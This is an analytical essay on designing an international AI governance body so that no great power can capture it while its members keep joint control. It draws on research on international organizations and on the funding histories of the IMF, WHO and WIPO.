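# Designing an international AI body that great powers cannot capture and members can still check

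## The two failures an international AI body has to avoid

An international AI body is an organization that states set up by treaty to do a job involving artificial intelligence that they do not trust one another to do alone. It might inspect data centres, license the training of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), or build such systems itself on its members' behalf. Any of these jobs takes money, staff and a place to work, and some state has to supply each. Suppose one member pays a third of the budget and another hosts the body's computers. The first can withhold its money and the second can send in the police. Either can use that power to sway the body's decisions, which is a good reason to take the power away. But if the body exceeds its mandate and ignores its members' protests, those two states may be the only ones able to stop it.

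In spring 2023, three cofounders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee work on superintelligence. The UN Secretary-General soon supported them. According to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024), within a year the search for a single institution had faded and many observers expected several overlapping ones. States have since signed a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, the UN has set up a scientific panel on AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has published a draft treaty.

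The internal rules of such bodies have received less attention than their functions. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals, leaves open even whether members should decide by consensus or by simple majority. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that the design of AI institutions is inseparable from the distribution of power, because states have leverage over markets, infrastructure and firms, while a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it. Besides writing rules, a drafter therefore has to ask what each state could do to the body regardless of what the treaty says.

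### What states create when they delegate

An international organization usually has four parts. A treaty sets out the mandate, meaning the body's tasks and its powers to carry them out. The states that join the treaty are the members. A governing board made up of some or all members makes the main decisions. A secretariat, the permanent staff under a director-general or similar head, does the daily work.

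Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, single out two properties that can make a formal organization better than states dealing with each other directly. The first is centralization, which means that one standing body handles the shared work. A single inspectorate, for example, can replace twenty national teams that would each have to negotiate access separately. The second is independence, which means that the body can act with some freedom from its members within a defined area. Without it, readers would have little reason to trust an inspector's report on a rival's data centre, because they might think a government had dictated it.

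Political scientists analyse the arrangement using the principal–agent model from economics. A principal (here the member states) gives an agent (here the body) authority to act on its behalf, but sets conditions and keeps the right to take that authority back. The agent has its own aims, so it may do something the principal does not want, and watching or punishing it takes effort.

In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues distinguish discretion from autonomy, which everyday talk of "independence" blurs. Discretion is the leeway a principal deliberately grants an agent because the task requires it. Autonomy is the room for manoeuvre the agent still has once the principal's controls are in place. An AI inspectorate could have wide discretion over which data centres to visit but very little autonomy, if members can punish it for visiting the wrong one.

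### Capture and runaway autonomy

International organizations attract opposite complaints. Hawkins and colleagues recount that at the time of the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Seattle, some critics called the WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank runaway bureaucracies, while others called them tools of the powerful. Judging between these charges requires definitions that can be tested against events.

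Capture means that one state, or a few acting together, steers the body's decisions against the agreed mandate for its own ends. An observer trying to establish capture would look for a decision that departs from the mandate or from the body's treatment of similar cases, a state that gains from the departure, and evidence of pressure, such as a threat to withhold money. Pressure that does not change a decision is only attempted capture, and a state that persuades a majority to approve something the treaty allows has not captured the body.

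The UN weapons inspections in Iraq show why capture has to be judged by what a body decides, and not only by the pressure on it. Hawkins and colleagues cite the inspectors as an agent with much discretion but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for specific results. Tierney, who co-wrote that chapter, comes close to the opposite conclusion in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (2008). By his account, in late 2002 and early 2003 the United States needed the inspectors to report that Iraq was in material breach of UN resolutions, because reluctant Council members would not otherwise vote for war. It tried repeatedly to shape their reports but had very little influence over them. The inspectors answered to the Council as a whole, where a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members,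 so no single government could give them new orders. Both accounts can be true, since the pressure was heavy but the inspectors did not give in to it during the months Tierney studies, which makes this a failed attempt at capture. The United States then invaded without the resolution, so even an inspectorate that nobody has captured cannot stop a state that is ready to act alone.

Runaway autonomy means that the body acts beyond its mandate in ways its members jointly oppose but cannot stop with the remedies open to them. Guzman (2012), in *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations*, compares the risk to Mary Shelley's monster. States can control the body they have made when they act together, but it can often act without them when they are not unanimous. Unlike Shelley's doctor, states see the danger in advance, and Guzman suspects that they may guard against it too much. More authority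 makes a body both more useful and more dangerous, and an overly cautious drafter can leave an inspectorate without the powers it needs to inspect.

Agency slack, the usual term for independent action that the principal does not want, is hard to observe directly. In *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) therefore inferred it across 16 UN institutions from whether members responded by hiring an evaluator, creating a monitoring committee, cutting the budget or cutting staff. They concede that budgets also fall for unrelated reasons and that some slack goes unpunished. The second limitation is serious for studying runaway autonomy, because there would be few such responses on record for a body that members cannot discipline.

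One of their examples also shows how easily the two failures are confused. In 2011 UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, admitted Palestine as a full member, with support from Russia and from African and Arab states. The United States objected, withheld its contributions and later left. Heldt and colleagues present this as a member state reacting to slack. But many members wanted the decision, so the objection of one member, even the largest contributor, was not joint opposition. By refusing to pay, the United States was putting pressure on a body that other members supported.

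### Independence on paper and in practice

A treaty can grant a body independence that it never has in practice. Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design*, distinguishes the autonomy that founders write into the rules from the autonomy a body actually has, and expects only a weak link between them. States want a new body to serve shared goals, but circumstances later change in ways they did not foresee, giving individual states reasons to use it for narrower goals. No court or police force holds them to the treaty, and amending it usually takes a supermajority, so they get around the rules informally. Doing so damages their reputation somewhat, which is why the written rules keep some force.

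Lall compares the World Food Programme with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to show how little formal structure can reveal. Both have almost every state as a member, a mandate on food security, an executive body drawn from about a quarter of the members for three-year terms, and some 4,000 staff. Yet in British and Australian government ratings of fifty organizations, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average and the FAO the fifth-lowest. Lall attributes such gaps to differences in autonomy in practice, and he offers three signs of it: officials propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the board's work programme; no single state can block a decision; and the body has income that does not come from states. Each sign can be checked in both the treaty and the record. If a board may decide by majority but never acts without its largest funder's consent, it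 meets the second condition in the treaty but not in practice.

Lall concludes that meddling by states does more harm than wayward officials do. Officials who want bigger budgets and more influence usually get them by making the organization perform well. If this conclusion holds for AI, a drafter should worry about capture first. It may hold for an inspectorate, but it is a less reliable guide for a body that builds frontier AI, because food agencies and development banks never held anything comparable to model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

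The three signs also affect members' control in different ways. Majority voting takes away each state's veto but makes it easier for the members to act together. Outside income weakens the hold that payers have on the body, both individually and as a group.

### Leverage held by one state and leverage held jointly

Member leverage is anything members can withhold or use to make the body change course. A state can use some of it alone, by stopping its payments, refusing visas to inspectors, casting a veto or sending police into a building on its territory. Members can use other leverage only jointly, because dismissing the head, rejecting a budget, narrowing the mandate or ordering a programme to stop normally takes a vote. Single-state leverage makes capture possible, and runaway autonomy becomes possible when joint leverage fails.

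A body can lose its independence and escape its members' collective control at the same time, so the two failures are not opposite ends of one scale. This has partly happened to the World Health Organization (WHO). Researchers at the Geneva Graduate Institute found that as donors gave more in earmarked voluntary contributions (money they choose to give and tie to particular uses), control of the WHO passed from its secretariat and its members collectively to individual donors. In *Money and multilateralism*, Graham describes a similar change in UN funding, from mandatory payments towards restricted voluntary ones, and calls the result an increasingly bilateral United Nations.

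States can also lose their joint leverage because of the safeguards they adopted against each other, as *Unintended Agency Problems* (Bradford, Gadinis and Linos, 2018) argues. At the founding, each government fears its rivals more than it fears the future secretariat. It insists on unanimity for important decisions, posts for its own nationals, a headquarters far from rival capitals and a mandate broad enough to include its favourite issues. Years later, these same features make it harder for all the members to control the secretariat. Staff from many countries become loyal to the institution, the broad mandate lets them choose their own priorities, and the unanimity rule lets a single government block any attempt to rein them in.

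Their main example is the European Union. Member states gave the European Commission and the European Court of Justice powers of implementation and interpretation because neither would serve one state against another. The Court, often at the Commission's request, then relied on sparse treaty language to give practical force to the free movement of people, and governments that disliked the result found it hard to reverse. The case shows how states can lose control of an institution by insulating it from one another's influence, although it is not a clear example of runaway autonomy because whether the Court exceeded its mandate is open to dispute.

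A veto can make the two failures hard to tell apart. In a body of twenty members where an order to stop needs unanimity, one state can keep a programme running when the other nineteen want it halted. To the nineteen, the body looks out of control. But if the twentieth state is directing the programme, it has captured the body, and the remedy is to remove its veto rather than add controls on the staff, which would do nothing.

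Even under a majority rule, a vote to stop the body has to be enforced. If the secretariat refuses to comply, someone, usually a particular state, has to freeze its accounts, cut its electricity or enter its building. Members can then exercise their joint leverage only through that state's power, which a drafter worried about capture would want to remove.

### A model body and five tests

A simple model body makes these trade-offs easier to calculate. It has 20 members and spends $2 billion a year, all from their contributions.

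| Members | Share each | Payment each | Payment as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 30% | $600 million | $600 million |
| State B | 20% | $400 million | $400 million |
| Eight middle payers | 5% | $100 million | $800 million |
| Ten small payers | 1% | $20 million | $200 million |

If A stops paying, the body loses as much as it would if six middle payers stopped together, and three times as much as all ten small payers could withhold. A can do this alone, while the six would have to agree on a demand and trust one another not to settle early. With one vote per state, the eighteen members other than A and B would hold nine-tenths of the votes and could pass almost any decision, but they would still depend on A and B for half the money to carry it out.

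Five events put any set of founding rules under strain:

1. The payment test: A stops paying. The body should be able to keep its essential work going until the other members fill the gap, and A should get no change of decision in return.
2. The dismissal test: A demands that the head go, after a report it dislikes. A alone should fail. The members together should still be able to remove a head who has broken the mandate.
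3. The seizure test: the host state, on whose territory the offices, staff or computers lie, takes the site by force. Much depends on what it finds there, since an empty office is worth far less than inspection files or model weights, and on whether the work can resume elsewhere.
4. The stop-order test: the members jointly order the body to halt a programme and it carries on. They need some means of enforcing the order that does not rely on the body's cooperation.
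5. The deadlock test: inspectors report that a dangerous training run is about to begin in B, and the members split over what to do. The rules should already fix the default outcome, meaning what happens when members fail to agree, and it should hand the decision neither to one state nor, without limits, to the staff.

A design can pass one of these tests in a way that makes another harder to pass. With a reserve of $600 million, the model body could replace A's money for a full year if A stopped paying. If all twenty members stopped paying to enforce a stop order, the same reserve would run the whole body for less than four months. This difference is useful because it protects the body from A for longer than from all its members together. But with a reserve of $2 billion, the body could operate without A's money for more than three years, and could keep running for a year after every member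 stopped paying.

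## Judging how much independence the task needs

An international body could assess the evidence about AI, inspect the places where companies and governments train it, license its developers, or build frontier systems itself. How much independence the body needs depends on which of these jobs it does, and mostly on what a powerful state would gain by capturing it and what damage it could do if its members lost control of it.

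### What each task puts at stake

An assessing body reads research and test results and reports on them. A state that captured it could soften a warning about its own companies or exaggerate the danger of a rival's system. The gain would be modest, because the report binds nobody and outside scientists can contradict it. A body that escaped its members' control would also do little damage, because governments could ignore its advice. Both problems would become more serious if another treaty required action based on the body's findings, for example by halting large training runs once it declares a danger.

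*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would divide control of such a body between scientists and states. Fifteen to twenty experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write an annual report, drawing on the reports of four working groups. A council of 40 states could then change the wording, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment. If all 40 voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so 14 states could block it. The working groups would publish their drafts as they went, so readers could compare the states' version with the drafts the experts had used.

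An inspectorate sends staff into data centres to check what members have declared. A state that captured it could get a clean report it had not earned, and perhaps see inside its rivals' facilities. The state could also steer inspectors towards one country's sites and use an unfair report as a pretext for sanctions. An inspectorate that escaped its members' control could leak trade secrets or raise a false alarm that some government acts on. But it can only observe and report, and members can refuse it entry, though they would then lose its information about everyone else.

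A licensing body decides who may train or release systems above some threshold. If a state captures it, the body's biased decisions take effect without anyone having to believe a report. The body could favour that state through delay alone, without refusing anyone a licence. If state A's companies get their licences in two months while state B's wait a year, A gains a ten-month lead, and the discrimination is visible only in the dates on the record. A licensing body that escaped its members' control could keep lowering its threshold until it governed ordinary software, or approve a dangerous system because refusing it would expose an earlier mistake. If national authorities carry out the body's decisions, members could still overrule it by telling those authorities to stop.

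A state would gain most from capturing a body that builds frontier AI. The state could direct the research towards its own military needs or get first use of each new system, partly at its rivals' expense. A builder that stopped answering to its members could train systems they had forbidden, and some writers fear that a developer of superintelligence could become too powerful for its members to control. Combining tasks adds to the problem, because a body that both built AI and licensed other developers would be ruling on its own competitors.

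### MAGIC, a sole developer without a board

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes furthest in this direction. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for systems that could outperform people at most valuable work. The paper proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would order cloud-computing providers to block any training run above a set amount of computation (the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations). They would also use export controls to keep AI chips from states that stayed out or broke the rules. MAGIC would lower the threshold as developers learned to do more with less computation.

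Researchers in a highly secure facility would first try to match existing capabilities with designs they could prove safe, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. If they could not prove safety, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. All signatories would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as medical discoveries.

The proposal includes a few suggestions about control. The United States and China might champion the project, with an initial coalition of supporters. The site should be neutral, such as Singapore, which is suggested partly because of its strong relationship with both powers. Every country could join, but Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security may require many countries to take part in the moratorium and only a few in the most advanced research. MAGIC would choose its researchers by weighing expertise, conflicts of interest, security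 checks and international representation, and it would vet findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member states.

MAGIC has no governing board, voting rule, procedure for appointing or removing a head, or scale of contributions. The MAGIC paper describes one possible scenario and leaves political feasibility and detailed enforcement rules to others, which is fair for a short paper. Even so, the missing rules cover the decisions most worth capturing, such as whether a system is safe enough to scale up, whether the threshold should fall, whether a finding is too dangerous to share, and whether a member's scientist is a security risk. Even at a neutral site, two problems would remain. If the United States and China made these decisions together, the other signatories would have given up the right to build advanced AI in exchange for benefits that two states control. If the staff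 made them, members with no researchers inside could not tell whether a system had really passed its safety test.

### What founders have granted on paper

Political scientists have tried to measure how much independence states gave earlier international organizations. Many arguments for such organizations assume that they have some independence from states, but Haftel and Thompson (2006) pointed out in *The Independence of International Organizations* that the field had neither properly defined this independence nor measured it. They listed the design features that make an institution independent, wrote rules for coding them, and applied the rules to regional integration arrangements, through which neighbouring states open trade and coordinate economic policy. In their sample of 30 regional organizations, they found no support for the idea that larger ones are more independent.

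Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, coded the formal rules of 72 regional and global organizations as they stood in 2010. They measured delegation and pooling separately, which a single score for independence would mix. Delegation is authority that states give to a secretariat, measured by whether staff can take the initiative in nine areas, such as drafting the budget or proposing a member's suspension. Pooling is authority that states give up to one another when they surrender their vetoes, measured in six areas by whether members can decide by majority, whether those decisions bind, and whether they need ratification at home. States that delegate risk staff pursuing their own agenda, while states that pool authority risk being outvoted.

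Delegation and pooling were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. The International Maritime Organization, which sets safety rules for shipping, takes many decisions by simple majority, but its staff do little more than support its committees. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, but the members keep their vetoes. The drafter of an AI treaty can therefore set delegation and pooling separately, and has to, because a rule that stops one state from vetoing decisions does not give the body's inspectors authority.

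Clubs of three to six states typically require unanimity on everything, whereas a global organization drops it in at least two or three of the six areas. Larger organizations also give their staff more authority. A narrow mandate goes with more majority voting but weaker staff. In an organization with one policy, the secretariat typically takes the initiative in one or two of the nine areas, against four or five in an organization with twenty policies. Staff also have less authority where one member is far stronger than the average. This effect (a standardized coefficient of −0.12) is almost as large as the effect of membership size (0.15). Hooghe and Marks suggest that dominant states may dislike constraining themselves and that small states may expect the dominant one to control the staff.

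A worldwide AI inspectorate would have many members, a single subject, and two members far stronger than the rest. If its founders followed past practice, they would accept majority voting fairly readily. But the narrow subject and the imbalance of power would both lead them to give the staff little power, which would be a poor fit for work that depends on inspectors choosing whom to visit. The pattern is loose, since the model explains only about a quarter of the variation in delegation. It also describes only the rules founders wrote down, not whether those rules worked.

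### Whether independence improves results

Lall tested that on 53 organizations. He scored each one's autonomy in practice from 0 to 6 on his three signs of it (staff initiative, majority decisions and outside income), using financial accounts and a survey of the organizations' heads. He scored autonomy on paper the same way, using treaties and rules of procedure. For performance, he used ratings by the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments.

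Scores for autonomy on paper and autonomy in practice differed in almost four-fifths of the organizations, and the correlation between them (0.35) was not statistically significant. Only autonomy in practice was associated with better performance. Each extra point of it went with a 0.11 increase in the governments' average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An extra point of autonomy on paper went with an increase of 0.02, which could easily be chance.

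Two food agencies differ in how much of their formal independence they have kept in practice. The FAO's constitution provides for majority votes on most matters, but its governing bodies almost always decide by consensus. The constitution also tells the director-general to propose policies, but committees of state delegates do this instead. At the World Food Programme, staff kept the powers they had on paper. During the Cold War they pushed through projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite informal opposition from the United States, historically the largest donor.

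These findings call for caution, partly because heads of organizations may overstate how much control they have. The governments that did the rating might also have favoured organizations that served them, although the five sets of scores agreed fairly well with one another and with surveys that included developing countries. Success may also earn an organization more freedom, rather than result from it. Lall checked for this with a statistical method that uses the technical complexity of an organization's work as a stand-in for its autonomy, and the result held, but he warns that he cannot prove complexity has no direct effect on performance.

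In the same study, organizations had more autonomy when their work was technical and when they had close alliances with partners outside government, such as charities and businesses. Ranjit Lall's 2023 book again points to alliances as a source of autonomy, along with tasks that an institution can carry out discreetly, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory*.

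Neither source of autonomy suits an AI body well. The partners with the most money and expertise are AI companies, which the body would inspect or license. An alliance with them that shielded the body from governments could give the companies influence over it, and through them the states where they are based. Technical complexity protects staff because governments cannot easily judge what they propose. But the leading AI states can get help from companies that know more than any new secretariat. Most other members cannot, so complexity would make it harder for weaker members to check the body's work without protecting it from the strongest.

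### Influence that leaves the rules intact

The IMF and the World Bank have the most pooling of the 72 organizations that Hooghe and Marks coded, and much of the best evidence of capture comes from these two. In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone (2011) argues that the United States can control the IMF with only 17 percent of the votes because the organization has two sets of rules, one formal and one informal. The formal rules apply in ordinary times. When the United States has an urgent interest, it takes temporary control through informal channels, and the other large members accept this because it keeps the United States committed to the institution.

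Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, tested the idea on loan programmes from 1992 to 2002. IMF loans come with conditions, which are reforms the borrower promises to make. If the United States intervenes to do favours, its important friends should face a narrower range of conditions, but only when they need the money badly enough to ask for help. Stone found this pattern, and he also found that in ordinary countries the IMF's staff had broad authority and adapted the conditions to local circumstances.

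The United States exerts influence through the staff's own power. The managing director controls which loan proposals reach the Executive Board, and the board may not amend them and almost always approves them unanimously. On Lall's index, staff control over proposals counts as a sign of autonomy. But if the United States settles the content with management beforehand, the same rule prevents other members from changing it. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Controlling Institutions*, a summary of a talk by Stone, most states that disagree abstain at the board instead of voting against.

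Other researchers have used the UN Security Council's temporary members as a test. A two-year seat makes a country's vote more valuable to the great powers without increasing its need for loans. *The Political Economy of International Organizations* (Dreher and Lang, 2016) reviews work by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, who found that temporary members receive more IMF programmes and World Bank projects. Further studies found that they get loans with fewer conditions, more optimistic IMF forecasts and better marks in World Bank project audits. The forecasts and audits are the closest parallel to an AI panel or inspectorate because they are expert judgements rather than money. However, two studies found that temporary membership had no such effect on lending by the Inter-American Development Bank.

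Dreher and Jensen studied 206 letters of intent, in which borrowers set out their promised reforms, from 38 countries between 1997 and 2003. Countries that voted more often with the United States in the UN General Assembly got fewer conditions, especially before elections. Countries not allied with the United States had to accept more conditions at election time.

Statistics of this kind show unequal treatment and a state that gains from it, but they do not show the pressure itself. To find evidence of pressure, Stone searched the IMF's archives, interviewed its staff and directors, and traced American intervention through crises in Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Argentina. Together, the statistics and the case histories make a strong case for intermittent capture. They also fit Lall's finding that formal rules guarantee little, but they cast doubt on part of his measure, because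 a secretariat can control every proposal and still be taking instructions.

### Evidence of drift

Drift, the gradual departure of staff from their mandate, is less severe than runaway autonomy but can lead to it. In 1999, Barnett and Finnemore made the best-known case for worrying about it. In Lall's summary, they argue that international bureaucracies use their legal authority and control of information to win freedom from the states that created them. The bureaucracies may then develop cultures that treat rules as ends in themselves, or muddled views of the world that lead to contradictory policies and an ever-wider mission. In later work, which Stone cites, Barnett and Finnemore argued that such organizations respond to failure by defining their problem more broadly.

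The IMF seems to be an example of this. Substantial conditions applied to 26 percent of its loan disbursements in the 1970s and 66 percent by the end of the 1980s. During the 1990s the conditions multiplied and extended to areas of domestic policy outside the IMF's traditional competence.

But the United States had originally insisted on conditions, over the objections of the other members. New problems also arose, from the Latin American debt crisis to the end of state planning in the former communist countries. And Stone found that the IMF did not impose extra conditions on the most vulnerable borrowers, as officials bent on expanding their power would have done. A growing list of tasks is therefore weak evidence of drift unless members opposed the growth. Barnett and Finnemore's broader claim also lacks systematic support. Lall points out that it rested on studies of single organizations,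 and his comparison of 53 organizations points the other way.

### From lenders and food agencies to AI

An international lender makes many decisions, each with limited stakes. If it gives an American ally a generous loan, the other members lose only a little, and they can tolerate that occasionally. Exempting one large training run from an AI body's rules might give a state a lead that its rivals could not close, so those rivals have much less reason to tolerate even one exemption.

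The balance of power would differ too. In Stone's theory, states delegate a great deal only where their long-term goals largely agree, as those of the IMF's main shareholders do on economic policy. Where conflicts of interest last, as in trade, weaker states delegate less because they fear that stronger rivals will capture the institution. The United States and China are lasting rivals over AI, which suggests that they and everyone else would give the body's staff little independence. Stone also observes that where no single member dominates, a few major members negotiate informal control among themselves. For an AI body, capture might then mean a private agreement between Washington and Beijing not to press for inspections of each other's most sensitive sites.

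Lall's result applies best to assessment, where outsiders can check the work, and less well to inspection. His explanation, that officials win larger budgets by performing well, holds only when donors can see results and take their money elsewhere. A food agency can count the people it has fed, but a good inspectorate may find no violations for years, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell from a bad one.

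The explanation is weakest for a sole developer like MAGIC, because its members would have banned all competitors and so could not move their money to one. Ratings of everyday performance are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, which are the main worry with a body that develops AI.

This is a reason to give staff freedom over the decisions a single state would most want to sway, and to keep joint control over irreversible steps. The four tasks then divide roughly as follows.

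| Task | Staff or experts decide alone | Members decide jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing | Which evidence to use and what it shows | Which topics to cover |
| Inspecting | Which sites to visit, when, and what to report | How to respond to a violation |
| Licensing | Whether an application meets the published test | The test itself and the threshold |
| Building | Research methods and daily security | Each large training run, each release, and any sharing of model weights |

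By this standard, the proposal for a UN panel gives states somewhat too much power, since 27 of them could rewrite a scientific finding, although the published drafts would reveal the change. MAGIC would need both the most insulation from any one state and the tightest collective control by its members. The two requirements are compatible in principle, because a body can refuse instructions from Washington or Beijing and still need its whole membership's approval before it starts a training run.

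### Signs of capture and drift

Observers of an AI body would rarely see anyone threaten it, but when it makes many similar decisions, they can count them. Suppose an inspectorate announces that it picks 40 sites a year at random from a long list, and half the listed sites are in state A. Random choice would select 12 or fewer sites in A less than 1 percent of the time, so if the inspectorate visits that few, something is probably wrong. An inspectorate that chooses sites by risk might have a good reason for the gap, but it should then be able to show its risk scores.

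A licensing body would make too few decisions for this method to work. Suppose three companies from A and three from other states apply, and the body approves only A's three. Even that lopsided result would occur one time in twenty if the three approvals were handed out at random. Dreher and Jensen had 206 letters to compare, and a licensing body making six decisions a year would need 34 years to produce as many decisions.

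With so few cases, the observer has to look at how each decision was made. The IMF's record suggests checking whether drafts change after one member has seen them but before the others have. Other warning signs are a board that approves everything unanimously while its critics abstain, and exemptions that coincide with a friendly government's election or with a vote that a great power needs to win. Haste can also be a sign. Dreher and Lang report research in which geopolitical factors shortened the preparation of World Bank projects, and projects with shorter preparation had worse results. The observer can see none of this unless the body keeps its drafts, logs its contacts with governments and gives written reasons for each exemption.

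Drift has other signs. Staff justify new programmes by reading the mandate ever more broadly. After a failure, the body asks for wider powers before explaining what went wrong. Inspectors complete every form on schedule but postpone visiting the site that worries them because it does not fit the procedure. Members start to receive summaries instead of data. In a body that builds AI, the plainest sign would be computers doing more work than the approved training runs require, which an auditor could check against usage records.

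Capture and drift can look alike early on, as they did when IMF conditions spread. One state repeatedly benefiting suggests capture, while objections from most members suggest drift. A lack of objections is harder to interpret, because states that disagreed with the United States at the IMF mostly kept quiet.

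## Choosing who pays

How much a member can hurt an international body by withholding money depends on the body's other sources of income. A body can get money from dues, gifts, fees or sales, returns on an endowment, or investors who own a share of it, and each source gives a different party power over it.

The amount needed depends on the body's task. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviews the budgets of 20 international organizations and estimates that an AI body would need roughly $5–50 million a year to build scientific consensus, $50–500 million to enforce standards and $1–10 billion to run joint research. If a large payer left, a few middle-sized states could keep funding a scientific panel, but they could hardly do the same for a body that builds AI.

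### Dues that members owe

Assessed contributions are dues that each member owes under a fixed scale. They go into a common budget, so no payer decides what its own money buys, but the largest payer can still threaten to withhold its share. The body cannot force a state in arrears to pay, so it takes away benefits instead. The UN suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023, and Curl suggests that an AI body could suspend access to its model evaluations, computing power or emergency help. Such penalties would hurt a small state far more than one with its own frontier AI companies. A body also needs room to be lenient with members that cannot pay. During Greece's debt crisis in 2011, the European physics laboratory CERN temporarily suspended the country's fees instead of expelling it.

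Curl would base dues on how much each member benefits from the body. The International Maritime Organization charges by the tonnage of a member's merchant fleet, and the WTO by a member's share of trade, so the states that benefit most pay most. An AI body that did this would depend more on the states most able to capture it. If the model body charged by computing power, and state A had 60 percent of the members' total, A's dues would double to $1.2 billion. Curl would cap each member's dues under such a scale. He also suggests separating votes from payment, as CERN does by giving every member one vote.

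### The World Health Organization and its donors

Voluntary contributions, especially earmarked ones, give individual donors leverage over the organization, as they have at the WHO. They can leave some programmes with a surplus and others short of money. A WHO paper on the organization's finances calls the underfunded programmes "pockets of poverty" and explains that they can exist even when the overall budget looks fully funded, because staff are not allowed to move the surplus to where they need it.

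In 2020–21, dues covered only 16 percent of the WHO's budget. Dues brought in $957 million, while voluntary contributions for specified purposes brought in $3.7 billion, according to Medical Xpress (2022). The Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that nine donors supplied more than 60 percent of the WHO's financing. Curl proposes that an AI body should be able to perform its core functions even if every voluntary contribution disappeared. The WHO fell far short of that standard.

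Evidence that donors swayed particular decisions is harder to find. Curl reports that some observers thought the WHO declared the coronavirus emergency too slowly because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. But those contributions were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026), which makes money a doubtful motive. An older dispute involving dues offers better evidence of pressure. When the United States held back part of its dues while Halfdan Mahler led the WHO, he spoke of a "financial hostage". Many people linked the withholding to the WHO's list of essential medicines, which American drug companies opposed (People's Health Movement, 2018).

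In 2022, WHO members agreed to raise their dues in steps to half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They have since approved two rises of 20 percent each, the second in May 2025 (WHO, 2025).

By then the WHO's largest payer was already leaving. President Trump ordered the US withdrawal on January 20, 2025, and it took effect on January 22, 2026, after a year's notice. The United States had been paying an average of $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to the US health department's *Fact Sheet*. It was therefore not obliged to pay more than four-fifths of the money. Despite the notice period, it also stopped paying its dues during 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (2026) reported the amount it left unpaid. Members suspended its voting rights for the 2027 Assembly, according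 to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, but that penalty puts little pressure on a government that says it has left.

The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It expected its staff to fall from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,360 by June 2026, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. It also cut the number of headquarters departments from 67 to 36 and gave up the scientific leadership of some clinical trials, including tuberculosis trials, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* (2026).

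Earmarking made the damage uneven. The United States had supplied nearly a fifth of the whole budget, but about half of the money for tuberculosis and three-quarters of that for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. Staff had little other money to fill the gaps. Of the $2.5 billion in voluntary contributions that supported the WHO's programmes in 2025, only 8 percent was fully flexible or restricted only by theme. During a serious Ebola outbreak, the WHO's fund for starting work on new outbreaks had fallen below $20 million, against a target of $100 million, according to *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026).

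None of this amounts to capture, because by its own account the United States left the WHO without getting what it wanted. It complained that the WHO had failed to adopt reforms and had not shown independence from other members' political influence, according to HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). A threat to leave gives a state the most leverage before it leaves. Afterwards, the leverage passes to the remaining funders. The Gates Foundation, which has no vote, became the WHO's largest single funder, and China became the largest contributor of dues.

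The 2022 reform would make the WHO less dependent on donors, but more slowly than the headline figures suggest. Two increases of 20 percent raise members' dues from $957 million to about $1.38 billion per two-year budget. That is a third of the reduced $4.2 billion budget, but it would have been only a quarter of the $5.3 billion first planned, so part of the progress comes from budget cuts. If the American share of the dues (23 percent in 2022) stays unpaid, the rest covers only about a quarter of the reduced budget. For dues to reach half of that budget, members would have to approve two more increases of about 23 percent each. They are due to decide on the next one in May 2027.

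### The World Intellectual Property Organization and its fees

At the other extreme, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) gets most of its income from fees and only a small part from members' dues. Inventors and companies pay these fees to use WIPO's systems for seeking patents and trademarks in many countries with a single application.

In April 2012 a Fox News editor broke the story that WIPO had supplied computer equipment to North Korea and Iran, according to The Weekly Standard (2013). A WIPO spokesperson described the equipment for North Korea as standard help for national patent offices. WIPO used a non-US channel to pay the Chinese company that did the work, according to a source cited in Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Calms Anxiety About Technical Assistance To North Korea* (2012). Schaefer argued in *U.S. Should Hold WIPO Accountable and Dissuade Future Violations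 of U.N. Sanctions* (2012) that the transfers broke both UN sanctions and American law. The State Department opened an investigation. But WIPO's income came mainly from fees, so withholding dues would have cost it very little, and its director-general, Francis Gurry, could resist. When a committee of the US House of Representatives arranged a briefing on the shipments, he stopped two senior staff from taking part, and the committee cancelled the briefing, Intellectual Property Watch reported.

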